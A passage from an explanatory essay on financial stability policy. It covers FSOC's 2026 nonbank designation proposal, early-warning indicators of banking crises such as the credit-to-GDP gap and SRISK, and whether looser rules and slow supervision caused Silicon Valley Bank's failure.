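| Starting point | Risky activities first, single firms only if that fails | No fixed order | Activities first |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Likelihood of distress | Assessed | Dropped | Assessed |
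| Harm that counts as a "threat" | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of finance's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |
| Off-ramp before designation | No separate step | No separate step | Council identifies remedies and generally expects a fix within 180 days |
| Growth as part of stability | No | No | Yes |

In the activities-based approach, the Council looks for risky practices across the market and asks existing regulators to deal with them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) that this is better than singling out individual firms. There is a good argument for this view. If ten hedge funds all make the same leveraged trade, designating the largest may just move the trade to the other nine, and the fire sale will be as bad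 as before. Designation is also unfair to the one fund that has to pay for extra supervision.

The approach works less well when the danger comes from one firm, as it did with AIG, or when no regulator has authority over the practice. It can also be slow. Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would normally encourage the responsible agency to act, perhaps by writing to it and waiting for a plan. If the agency's response was inadequate, the Council could publish a formal recommendation, which the agency could decline. The Council would start considering a firm for designation only after concluding that this route had failed or couldn't work, and the off-ramp could then add another six months.

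Former officials Ben Bernanke, Janet Yellen, Timothy Geithner and Jacob Lew objected to a similar plan in 2019 because they thought it would largely disable designation. Yellen later chaired the Council when it reversed that plan. Treasury officials said in 2023 that a designation under the 2019 guidance could take six years. The Council concedes in the new proposal that its approach may delay action against a threat that designation would address more effectively, but it thinks the benefits are worth the delay.

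A cost-benefit analysis of designation depends heavily on the company's chance of failure, which nobody knows. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $400 billion, and supervision would halve the chance of it at a cost of $600 million a year. If the chance of failure is 1 in 200 each year, supervision is worth $1 billion a year and the company should be designated. If it is 1 in 500, supervision is worth only $400 million a year and the company should not be designated. Failures are so rare that no statistical test could tell these two cases apart. The cost of supervision is also uncertain, because the Federal Reserve wouldn't yet have written the rules.

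The estimate also tends to be lowest when risk is building up. One measure the Council says it might use is "distance to default", which in its simplest form is the number of standard deviations a company's assets would have to fall before they were worth less than its debts. If a company has assets of 100, debts of 90 and asset volatility of 5% a year, the distance is 2, and under a normal distribution the chance of falling that far is about 2.3%. After a few calm years, measured volatility might be 2.5%. The distance would then be 4 and the chance about 0.003%, some 700 times lower, although the company would owe as much as before. Value-at-risk had the same problem before 2008.

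The Council has tried to guard against this. Under the new proposal, as under the 2019 guidance, it would estimate the likelihood of distress assuming a weak economy and stress across the whole financial industry. The proposal also makes clear that the Council would not need to find that distress was reasonably likely. Even with these safeguards, a Treasury secretary who doesn't want to designate any firm would have plenty of ways to justify that choice. American Banker's article on the proposal is titled *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, and describes it in similar terms.

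The newest part is that the Council would consider whether financial rules impose "undue burdens" that hold back growth, and would count this as a potential risk to stability. The Council was set up to notice dangers that others have missed, and it would now spend part of its time looking for rules to relax. This is partly reasonable, since borrowers find it harder to repay their debts in a stagnant economy. But growth is usually strong in the years when leverage builds up, and the rules that restrain leverage will look most burdensome then.

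The Council's members voted unanimously to propose the new guidance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). In July the Council was still working on a final version (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). The Treasury's account of the 29 September meeting, reprinted as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 version remains in force until the Council adopts a replacement.

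### The British and European versions

Britain gave its equivalent body, the Financial Policy Committee, more power. The committee is part of the Bank of England, and its members include the governor, the head of the markets regulator and several outside experts. A Treasury official attends but can't vote. The committee sets the countercyclical buffer for British banks. It can also issue binding directions to the two main financial regulators, for example on the leverage ratio or on how large a mortgage may be relative to the borrower's income. Parliament has to approve each of these tools in advance, but not each use of them.

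In March 2020 the British committee cut the countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero within days of the pandemic reaching the markets. FSOC has no comparable power. For most purposes, though, the British committee also relies on recommendations. In 2014, to limit risky mortgages, it recommended that no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages be for at least 4.5 times the borrower's income, and the regulators complied. They presumably knew that the committee could ask Parliament for stronger powers if they refused, and it did ask for them soon afterwards.

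Its binding powers also cover only what those regulators oversee. The leveraged pension strategies that caused the fire sale of September 2022 fell partly under a separate pensions regulator, and many of the funds were based abroad. The committee had looked at the risks of leverage in such funds in 2018, but it recommended a specific minimum level of resilience for them only after the crisis.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up in 2010, is weaker than either. It brings together central bankers and supervisors from across the EU under the president of the European Central Bank. It can issue warnings and recommendations, publicly if it chooses, and the recipients of a recommendation must act or explain why they haven't. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets. Three years later it judged that six of them hadn't done enough and sent them recommendations.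 A housing boom can do a lot of damage in three years, though the warnings may have had some effect, since several of these governments did tighten their mortgage rules.

### What a council without daily powers can do

FSOC doesn't examine firms or write most of the rules they follow, but it can get an agency to act by making inaction embarrassing. An agency can reject an FSOC recommendation but must explain why in writing. In August 2012 the SEC abandoned a plan to reform money market funds because its chair couldn't find a majority. FSOC responded in November by proposing its own recommendations, and the SEC adopted new rules in 2014.

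The Council identified the right danger and pressed the right agency to act, but it had no way to ensure that the resulting rules worked. The 2014 rules allowed certain funds to restrict withdrawals if their liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, this seems to have given investors a reason to leave before a fund reached that level, and the funds needed emergency support again.

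The threat of designation can be useful in the same way, if firms believe it. GE Capital had a reason to shrink because it could escape supervision it was paying for. A firm today faces a power that the Council hasn't used since 2014 and that the Treasury secretary would prefer not to use. The Council's members are also mostly heads of other agencies, who have their own laws to enforce and rarely want colleagues to tell them that their part of the system is dangerous.

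Speed is a harder problem, and better members wouldn't entirely solve it. The final stage of MetLife's review took 17 months, from July 2013 to December 2014, in a calm period and before the Council added extra steps in 2019. In the crisis, about 18 months passed between the first sharp fall in the subprime index and the rescue of AIG. If the Council had existed in early 2007 and had picked out AIG immediately, it might barely have finished designating the company by the time of the rescue, and the Federal Reserve would only have been starting to write its rules. Designation can only help with firms that a council picks out years before they look dangerous, when it is hardest to show that distress is likely.

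## Early-warning indicators and their record

A council that has to identify dangers years in advance needs early-warning indicators. Economists have tested many by checking whether they were unusual in the years before past crises. Measures of credit have done best, but most warnings from even the best indicators are false alarms, and few authorities have acted on them firmly.

### Hits, false alarms and rare events

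An indicator such as credit growth counts as a warning signal when it exceeds a chosen threshold. The hit rate is the share of crises preceded by a signal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods with a signal. A lower threshold catches more crises but also produces more false alarms.

An indicator with a respectable hit rate can still be wrong most of the time, because quiet periods greatly outnumber crises. Suppose that a crisis follows within three years in 10% of cases, and that an indicator catches two thirds of the crises but gives false alarms in one fifth of the quiet cases. In 1,000 cases:

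| | Crisis follows | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 67 | 180 | 247 |
| No signal | 33 | 720 | 753 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 67 of the 247 signals, or about 27%, come before a crisis. The indicator is still useful, because a signal raises the probability of a crisis from 10% to about 27%, and the absence of a signal lowers it to about 4%. But a supervisor who acts on every signal will be wrong nearly three times out of four. For half the signals to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 7%. If crises followed in only 4% of cases instead of 10%, just 12% of the indicator's signals would come before a crisis.

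Researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to compare indicators without choosing a threshold. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that the indicator is higher before a randomly chosen crisis than in a randomly chosen quiet period. The area does not account for how rare crises are, so most of an indicator's alarms can still be false even when it scores well.

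### The credit-to-GDP gap

Basel III uses the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide for the countercyclical buffer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains that the gap did better than the alternatives, including GDP growth, bank profits and asset prices. Property and share prices tended to fall back towards their trends long before financial trouble began, so a regulator who relied on them would have released the buffer too early.

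The calculation has three steps:

1. **The ratio.** Divide credit by GDP and multiply by 100. Credit ideally means all the debt of households and non-financial businesses, whoever lent the money, because banks can suffer from a boom that others financed.
2. **The gap.** Estimate the ratio's long-run trend and subtract it from the ratio.
3. **The guide.** If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the suggested buffer is zero. If it is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

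The trend comes from a standard statistical tool called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If *c* is the ratio in each quarter and *m* is the trend, the filter picks the values of *m* that minimise

Σ(*c*ₜ − *m*ₜ)² + λ Σ[(*m*ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ) − (*m*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the actual ratio, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. Economists normally use 1,600 for business cycles, but the Basel guide uses 400,000, which suits credit cycles about four times as long as business cycles. The filter is one-sided, so the trend for any quarter depends only on data up to that quarter.

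In the first quarter of 2006, British credit was £1,708.1 billion and GDP was £1,271.4 billion, a ratio of 134.3%. The trend was 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 points and the suggested buffer was 2.5% × 4.2 ÷ 8, or about 1.3%. The same calculation for other quarters gives:

| UK | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2004 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| First quarter of 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
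| Second quarter of 2006 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2006 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| First quarter of 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide reached its maximum a year before the run on Northern Rock. But the figures are published with a delay, and banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase. If the Bank of England had followed the guide and given full notice, the entire 2.5% buffer would have taken effect only in late 2007, and banks would have entered the crisis with part of it.

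The last row shows two further problems. The gap was still growing in early 2009, partly because GDP was falling, so it was useless for deciding when to release the buffer. The Committee knew this and told authorities to watch for losses and signs of market stress instead. The trend had also risen 37 points in ten years, because a long boom gradually raises the trend that the filter estimates. After such a boom, credit can grow quickly for years before the gap turns positive again.

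The Committee tested the gap on 24 past banking crises, which it sorted into three groups:

| Crises | Number | Average gap three years before | Average gap in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 16.0 | 17.1 |
| Other crises with domestic causes | 9 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Crises from international exposures | 6 | −1.9 | 2.7 |

The gap was large well before the worst crises, including those in Finland, Norway and Sweden around 1990. It was a poor warning when banks lost money abroad. Germany's gap averaged −11.2 points in the year before the 2007 crisis because credit at home was weak, even though German banks had bought American mortgage securities. These results also somewhat overstate the guide's reliability, since the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at the same crises.

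### Three tests on past crises

*Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) tested a version of the gap five years before the crisis. It covered 34 countries and 38 crises from 1970 to 1999, and calculated each year's gap using only data up to that year. The gap, which adds up several years of rapid credit growth, predicted crises better than a single year of it did.

| Signal, one year ahead | Crises caught | Approximate false-alarm rate |
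|---|---|---|
| Credit gap above 4 points | 79% | 18% |
| Credit gap above 7 points | 55% | 11% |
| Credit gap above 10 points | 37% | 7% |
| Credit gap above 4 points and share prices 40% above trend | 42% | under 5% |

Thirty-eight crises in about 1,000 country-years is a base rate of just under 4%. At that rate, roughly one in seven signals from the first row would come before a crisis, compared with one in four from the last row. The combined signal is more believable but misses more than half of the crises. Borio and Lowe had too little property price data to test, and think this may explain some of the misses in East Asia and Latin America. They also counted a signal as a success if it appeared in the same year as the crisis, which would often be too late to act.

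*Credit Booms Gone Bust*, by Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor (2012), covers a much longer period, with yearly data from 1870 for 14 developed countries. It estimates the chance of a crisis from growth in inflation-adjusted bank loans over the previous five years. When average loan growth over those years was one standard deviation (about 7 percentage points) higher, the yearly chance of a crisis was about 2.8 percentage points higher, a big difference given an average chance of just under 4%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.72, about the same as for some newly published tests for prostate cancer. Growth in the money supply predicted crises nearly as well before the Second World War but much worse after it, when banks relied more on other kinds of borrowing.

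Adding share prices to their model raised the area only to 0.73. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) find in *Predictable Financial Crises* that asset prices matter a great deal when they rise together with credit. Their data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 (Greenwood 2024). A country is in the "red zone" when three-year credit growth is in the top fifth of past experience and three-year growth in asset prices is in the top third. The relevant prices are share prices for businesses and house prices for households.

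After such a joint boom in credit and asset prices, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither was growing unusually fast. VoxEU's *Predictable financial crises* gives 37% for joint booms in the household sector. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that crises are a largely predictable result of booms, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann argue that surprise is almost built into crises.

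Acting on a red-zone warning can be worthwhile even though a 40% chance means that most red zones pass without a crisis in the next three years. Schularick and Taylor found that output was about 8% below its trend five years after a postwar crisis. Suppose a restraint on lending would cut the chance of a crisis by a quarter. In the red zone, this would save 40% × ¼ × 8%, or 0.8% of output on average. In normal times it would save 0.14%. If the restraint costs 0.5% of output, it is worth imposing in the red zone but not in normal times. The assumed reduction of a quarter is uncertain, because the evidence that booms predict crises doesn't establish how many crises a given restraint would prevent.

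### Missed crises and false alarms

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested whether more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, were related to how badly the 2008 crisis hit 107 countries. They measured severity by combining changes in GDP, share prices, the exchange rate and credit ratings. Hardly any of the possible causes were reliably related to severity. Rose and Spiegel concluded that early-warning systems face an even harder task, because they must also predict when a crisis will come.

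This is a serious result, but it tests something slightly different. A country whose exports collapsed because its customers were in recession counts as badly hit in their data, even if its banks were sound. We shouldn't expect a credit indicator to identify such a country. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos studied the same crisis with different measures and found that countries with large foreign-currency reserves did better. Still, a finance minister would also want warning of imported recessions, and domestic credit figures are little help with them.

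Historians of crises raise another objection. Bordo (2017) argues that many crises with serious recessions didn't follow a credit-driven boom in asset prices. He finds only two that clearly did, the Depression of 1929 to 1933 and the crisis of 2007 and 2008, and he doubts the first, which he thinks owed more to the failures of the Federal Reserve and the gold standard. This doesn't directly contradict the 40% figure, because Greenwood and colleagues measure how often crises follow booms, while Bordo asks how often booms come before crises. Booms could be dangerous even if many crises had other causes. But if Bordo is right, a supervisor who watches only for booms will miss many crises.

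Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, attack the gap itself. They calculated the US gap as policymakers would have seen it at the time and compared it with the gap estimated later from all the data. The revisions were about as large as the gap. Corrected statistics had little to do with this. Most of the change came from the trend, because the filter can't tell whether the latest rise in credit is part of a lasting change or a passing boom until it has several more years of data. (The very smooth trend that Basel chose suffers less from this than most of the others they tried.)

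Edge and Meisenzahl then counted an alarm whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its values so far. Later data confirmed at most 40% of these alarms, whichever method they used for the trend. Several methods gave alarms between 2001 and 2003 that later disappeared. If regulators had responded with a 2% buffer, and banks had wanted a further 1% cushion, they would have been short of $58.8 billion of capital in late 2001 and $67.3 billion in mid-2003. Edge and Meisenzahl use one estimate in which each missing dollar of capital reduces lending by $1.86. On that estimate, lending would have been about $110 billion to $125 billion lower just after a recession.

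Those alarms may not have been false. The Basel Committee's figures put the US gap between about 7 and 12 points throughout the five years before August 2007. Under its guide, American banks would have needed a capital buffer of at least 1.5% for the whole period. A warning in 2002 was early by the standards of most tests, but mortgage lending was about to become much worse, and the extra capital would have been useful in 2007. Later estimates of the trend also use data on how the boom ended, which aren't available when a warning is needed. An indicator can therefore be useful even if it differs from its revised version, provided the figure available at the time tends to be high before crises.

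*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics of the gap, accepts many of their points but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. It reports that the critics are particularly concerned about emerging economies, where credit may grow quickly simply because more people are getting access to banks for the first time.

Models also tend to be less accurate at predicting crises that weren't in the data used to build them. When Schularick and Taylor predicted crises after 1983, the area under the curve was 0.76 with a model based on the full period, but 0.65 when they used only earlier data for each prediction. There are too few crises to estimate the lower figure precisely. Its standard error was about 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from barely better than chance (0.5) to nearly 0.8.

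### SRISK, CoVaR and calm markets

After 2008, economists tried to build measures of systemic risk from share prices, because these are available daily for individual firms, while credit figures are published quarterly for whole countries.

SRISK, developed by Viral Acharya, Robert Engle, Christian Brownlees and others, estimates how much capital a firm would be missing after a market crash. The usual crash is a 40% fall in share prices over six months. If the firm should have capital equal to a share *k* of its assets, then

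SRISK = *k* × debt − (1 − *k*) × (1 − expected fall in the firm's shares) × market value of its shares

with *k* normally set at 8%. The expected fall comes from how the firm's shares have moved with the market. Adding up the shortfalls of all firms gives a figure for the whole system.

Consider the same bank in a nervous market and in a boom, in billions of dollars:

| | Nervous market | Boom |
|---|---|---|
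| Debt | 900 | 1,100 |
| Market value of shares | 100 | 150 |
| Expected fall in its shares in a crash | 40% | 30% |
| SRISK | 16.8 | −8.6 (no shortfall) |

The bank has borrowed another $200 billion, yet its measured shortfall has disappeared because investors value its shares more highly and the shares have recently been less sensitive to the market. The volatility paradox therefore also affects a measure that regulators might use to detect it.

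CoVaR, by Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, extends value-at-risk from a trading desk to the financial system. It is the system's value-at-risk when a given firm is in a given state. Suppose the system loses more than $50 billion in 5% of weeks when a bank is in its normal state, and more than $80 billion in 5% of weeks when that bank is in distress. The $30 billion difference is the bank's ΔCoVaR. It measures how strongly the bank's distress is associated with the system's, but can't establish which caused the other.

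CoVaR estimates based on current prices look mild in a boom for the same reason SRISK does. The Basel Committee found a similar pattern in credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, which were below average before 2007 and rose quickly once the trouble began. Market prices can reflect only the risks that investors have noticed, and investors generally worry too little during a boom.

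Adrian and Brunnermeier knew of the problem and also built a forward-looking version, which predicts a firm's future ΔCoVaR from its size, leverage and reliance on short-term funding. Its values for late 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR they measured during the crisis. SRISK is likewise better at comparing firms than at judging the overall danger. In early 2005 it already ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to the total. A supervisor could have used that list to decide which firms to examine first, although the total would not have seemed urgent.

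### Machine learning

Several researchers have hoped that machine learning would find patterns that simpler statistics miss, such as the joint effect of credit and house prices. The main obstacle is that crises are rare. Schularick and Taylor's sample has 1,272 country-years but only around 50 crises, and a flexible model can easily fit the peculiarities of those crises without learning anything that applies to the next one.

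In a 2019 comparison by Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz, machine-learning models fitted past data better than an ordinary regression did, but didn't predict later crises any better. A Bank of England team using data from 1870 onwards did find that machine learning improved predictions. Its models relied mostly on credit growth and the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates, which largely confirmed what economists already suspected.

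Crises come in international waves, so the way a model is tested matters a lot. If a researcher tests it on randomly held-back countries and years, the model may learn from France in 2008 and "predict" Germany in 2008, using information nobody had in 2006. Schularick and Taylor's results suggest how much such information could help. When they added data on which years were bad worldwide to a simple version of their model, the area under the curve rose to 0.95.

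In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (2025), Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS avoided the shortage of crises by forecasting market stress, which is more common. They studied the US markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. Their best method reduced forecasting errors by up to 27% compared with a simple model based on past stress, and did particularly well from three to twelve months ahead. Such forecasts could help a central bank prepare for market stress like that of March 2020. The results are weaker evidence about banking crises, which build up over many years and may not disturb these markets until late.

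### Did anyone act on the warnings?

The Basel Committee told authorities to publish the Basel guide and take it into account, but said that it need not dominate their decisions. This gives authorities more discretion than the automatic rule that Brunnermeier and colleagues had proposed in 2009. The EU wrote the Basel approach into law in 2013 and left the level of the buffer to each country (ESRB, 2014).

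The pandemic was the first big test of whether authorities had built up anything to release.

| | Countercyclical buffer just before March 2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 1%, due to rise to 2% in December 2020 | Cut to zero, then 2% from July 2023 |
| Euro area | Above zero in five of 19 countries, at 0.25% to 1.5% | Mostly released, then raised in many countries from 2022 |
| United States | Zero | Zero |

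Britain had the best record of the three. The Financial Policy Committee announced a buffer of 0.5% in March 2016 but withdrew it in July, after the vote to leave the EU. It tried again in 2017, and the buffer reached 1% in November 2018. The Basel guide still implied a buffer of zero, because the boom of the 2000s had pushed up the trend and left Britain's credit gap far below zero.

In the euro area, Slovakia, Lithuania, Ireland, France and Luxembourg had countercyclical capital buffers in force. Germany had announced a 0.25% buffer, but it wasn't due to take effect until July 2020, and Italy and Spain had none. Banks in most of the currency area therefore had almost no such capital for regulators to release.

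The Federal Reserve has never set its countercyclical buffer above zero. In 2016 it adopted a policy of using the buffer when risks were meaningfully above normal. In March 2019 it voted four to one to leave the buffer at zero. Lael Brainard, who had argued that a long expansion was a good time for banks to build up capital, dissented. The majority could correctly reply that stress tests already required large American banks to hold a lot of capital, but the Fed can't release that capital in a downturn as simply as it can release the buffer.

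None of this tests whether a buffer would have been ready for a credit bust, because the 2020 shock came from a pandemic. But it does suggest that authorities want more certainty than the indicators can provide. Borio and Lowe seem, on the whole, to have been too optimistic in expecting bank supervisors to act on weaker evidence than central banks would when setting interest rates. They reasoned that an unnecessary rise in capital requirements would attract less criticism than an unnecessary rise in interest rates.

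One response is to aim the buffer more narrowly. The Basel rules now include a sectoral version that applies to only one kind of lending, such as home loans. An authority can then act on a housing boom without arguing that all credit is excessive. Switzerland has used a sectoral buffer for mortgages since 2013.

A growing number of countries rely less on forecasting. They keep the buffer above zero even when risks look ordinary, so that they can release it in any crisis, including one that no credit indicator could predict. The Bank of England treats 2% as the normal level. But banks then have to hold the capital in quiet years too, which would cost about as much each year as the 2% G-SIB surcharge in the earlier example.

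## How the rules were loosened, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Holding capital costs a bank money every year, and the disaster it guards against may be decades away, so banks ask for looser rules in quiet years. American banks got them in 2018 through the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which passed with votes from both parties. The act raised the main threshold for the Dodd-Frank Act's stricter rules from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. It released banks with less than $100 billion almost immediately and let the Federal Reserve keep whichever rules it thought necessary for those between $100 billion and $250 billion.

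It kept few of them. The Federal Reserve's tailoring rule of October 2019 sorted large banks into four categories, mainly by size, and the lightest was for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, grew into this category in 2021. Under the old rules its foreign business would have put it in a stricter group, so the difference was large:

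| Duty | Old rules | After 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full requirement | None |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Counted in capital | Bank could leave them out |
| Federal Reserve's stress test | Every year | Every two years, with SVB's first due in 2024 |
| Bank's own required stress tests | Twice a year | None |

There was a reasonable case for relief. A bank with $60 billion of assets needs much the same stress-testing department as a bank with $600 billion, so the rules were most expensive, relative to size, for the smallest banks they covered. Most of these banks took deposits and made loans, and few had trading businesses like Lehman Brothers'. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's rulemaking after the crisis, suggested a threshold of $100 billion in 2014. Barney Frank, co-author of the Dodd-Frank Act, also thought $50 billion was too low. (By 2018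 Frank was a director of Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend as SVB.)

The Federal Reserve's staff expected the 2019 changes to reduce required capital at large banks by about 0.6% and required liquid assets by about 2%. But these were totals for the whole group, and the relief for a particular bank could be much greater. The Congressional Budget Office had warned that the 2018 bill would slightly raise the chance of a large bank failing, and Lael Brainard voted against the 2019 rule.

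### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB's customers were mostly start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. When investors poured money into technology in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited it at SVB, and the bank's deposits tripled in two years, from $62 billion to $189 billion. ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of the deposits were uninsured. The government insures only up to $250,000 per customer, and a start-up that has just raised money may keep many millions in one account.

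SVB couldn't lend out that much money so quickly, so it bought bonds, mostly government-backed mortgage securities. They carried almost no risk of default but paid a low fixed rate for many years. A bond's duration, measured in years, is roughly the percentage of its value it loses when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The largest part of SVB's portfolio, $91 billion of bonds, had a duration of about six years. Market rates rose by about three points after SVB bought them, which implies a loss of about 18%. The actual loss by the end of 2022 was about 17%, or $15 billion.

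Almost none of this loss affected the bank's reported strength. A bank that declares that it will hold a bond to maturity can record it at cost, and SVB had done so with the $91 billion. It classed most of its other bonds as available for sale. Banks must record these at market prices, but the losses bypass earnings. US rules also let all but the largest and most international banks leave these losses out of regulatory capital, and the tailoring rule allowed SVB to keep doing so as it grew. The notes to its accounts gave the market value of both groups, so anyone could have worked out the following:

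| SVB at the end of 2022 | CET1 capital | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $13.7 billion | 12.0% |
| After losses on bonds available for sale | $11.8 billion | 10.4% |
| After losses on all bonds | $0.7 billion | 0.6% |

The second and third rows assume that the bank recovers about 27% of its losses through lower taxes. But a failing bank has no profits for its losses to offset, and without the tax relief, this bank's losses exceeded its capital.

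SVB could have survived this if its depositors had stayed, because the bonds would eventually have paid in full. But venture funding fell sharply in 2022, and the start-ups began spending their deposits. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day. Like Credit Suisse a few days later, SVB had not prepared properly to borrow from its central bank.

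Consultants at Charles River Associates found no evidence that social media caused the speed of the run, though many people blamed it, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Most of the discussion on social media came after the failure was inevitable. The bank's customers were unusually well connected even without it, since a few venture capital funds could each advise dozens of companies to withdraw their money.

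The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means losses for uninsured depositors. The systemic-risk exception lifts this requirement when following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Using the exception requires two-thirds majorities at both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and the agreement of the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president. On 12 March regulators used it for SVB and Signature, and the government protected every depositor. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks against bonds at their face value, even though rising interest rates had lowered the bonds' market value. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits cost about $16 billion, and it later set a levy on larger banks to recover the money.

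This badly weakened the argument for the higher threshold. Congress had assumed that banks of this size could generally fail without endangering others, but five years later the authorities formally decided that two of them couldn't.

### Did weaker rules cause the failure?

Barr, then vice chair for supervision, led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little about the problems they found. Finally, it blamed the tailoring rule and a less assertive style of supervision.

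The case against the managers is hard to dispute. They removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising interest rates. When their own model showed too much of this risk in 2022, they changed its assumptions about how long deposits would stay.

The case against the rules is weaker. The review conceded that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made SVB more resilient (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

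The review estimated that under the old liquidity coverage ratio, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Had the rule still applied, the bank would presumably have changed its balance sheet to comply. But the ratio assumes that ordinary companies withdraw at most 40% of their uninsured deposits in 30 days, and SVB was about to lose more than 80% of its total deposits in two days. Long-term Treasury bonds also count as liquid assets at their current market value, so SVB could have complied and still lost heavily when rates rose.

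Under the old capital rule, SVB would have reported the ratio in the middle row of the table, 10.4%, which was still well above the minimum. Managers who watched the ratio fall during 2022 might have raised capital while investors were calm, or they might have reclassified more bonds as held to maturity to keep the losses out of it. Only a rule that counted the losses on every bond would have shown that SVB was nearly insolvent, and neither the old rules nor the new ones counted them all.

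Critics of the review also point out that supervisors had found many problems at SVB. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks (Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*). Supervisors had criticised its liquidity stress tests in late 2021. In April 2022, 11 months before the run, the bank's improved testing framework projected a $35 billion funding gap in a 30-day stress scenario, according to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can’t Be Handled at Meetings Speed*.

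American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argues that inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate rises, not the 2018 reform, belong among the causes of SVB's failure. But higher rates affected every American bank and most survived, so they explain when SVB got into trouble better than why it was so exposed.

Michelle Bowman, then a member of the Board, complained in June 2023 that the review was the work of one Board member, and that staff had prepared it quickly from a limited number of unattributed interviews. After succeeding Barr as vice chair, she commissioned a new review from a consulting firm, Starling, and announced its first findings in September 2026. Starling concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. It found that they were slow to act because staff thought it safer to wait until they were certain, and often didn't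 know who had the authority to decide. It also found that neither the 2018 changes nor instructions from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who oversaw the tailoring rule, had caused the delay.

The new review has its own problems. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first instalment as a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. A letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) alleges that Starling had a significant conflict of interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had objected to Starling's connections with Quarles, said the findings appeared to "rewrite history".

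Still, the two reviews contradict each other less than the politicians do. Tailoring could have lowered SVB's requirements without slowing its supervisors. Both reviews describe supervisors who were reluctant to act, but Barr's review partly blames a change of culture under Quarles (KQED), while Starling blames a much older habit. This is hard to settle through interviews. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls the conclusions about supervisory culture the most interesting in Barr's review but also the most nebulous.

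The looser rules probably made SVB weaker, but the old ones might not have stopped the run. Supervisors had a better chance of stopping it, because they had about a year's notice and could have demanded changes under either set of rules.

### Capital proposals from 2023 to 2026

SVB's failure briefly turned policy towards tighter rules. In July 2023, regulators proposed a US version of the final Basel III package. It would have made every bank with at least $100 billion of assets count losses on bonds available for sale, and raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by about 19%.

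To fight the proposal, the banks' lobby groups ran television advertisements, some during American football games, warning that mortgages and small-business loans would become more expensive. In September 2024 Barr outlined a milder version with an increase of about 9%, but the regulators never adopted it. Barr gave up the vice chair's post in early 2025 and stayed on the Board.

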